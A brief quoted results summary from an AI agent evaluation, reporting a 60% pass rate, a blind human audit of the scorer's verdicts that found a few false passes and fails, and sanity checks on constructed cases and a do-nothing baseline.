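> The agent passed 300 of 500 runs (60%), and every run received a verdict. Two reviewers, who could not see the verdicts, checked 50 random passes and 50 random fails. They found 4 false passes, 6 false fails and no unclear cases. The corrected success rate is also 60% (95% interval 53% to 67%), and about 10% of verdicts are wrong (4% to 15%). The scorer gave the right verdict on all seven constructed cases, and a do-nothing agent scored zero.
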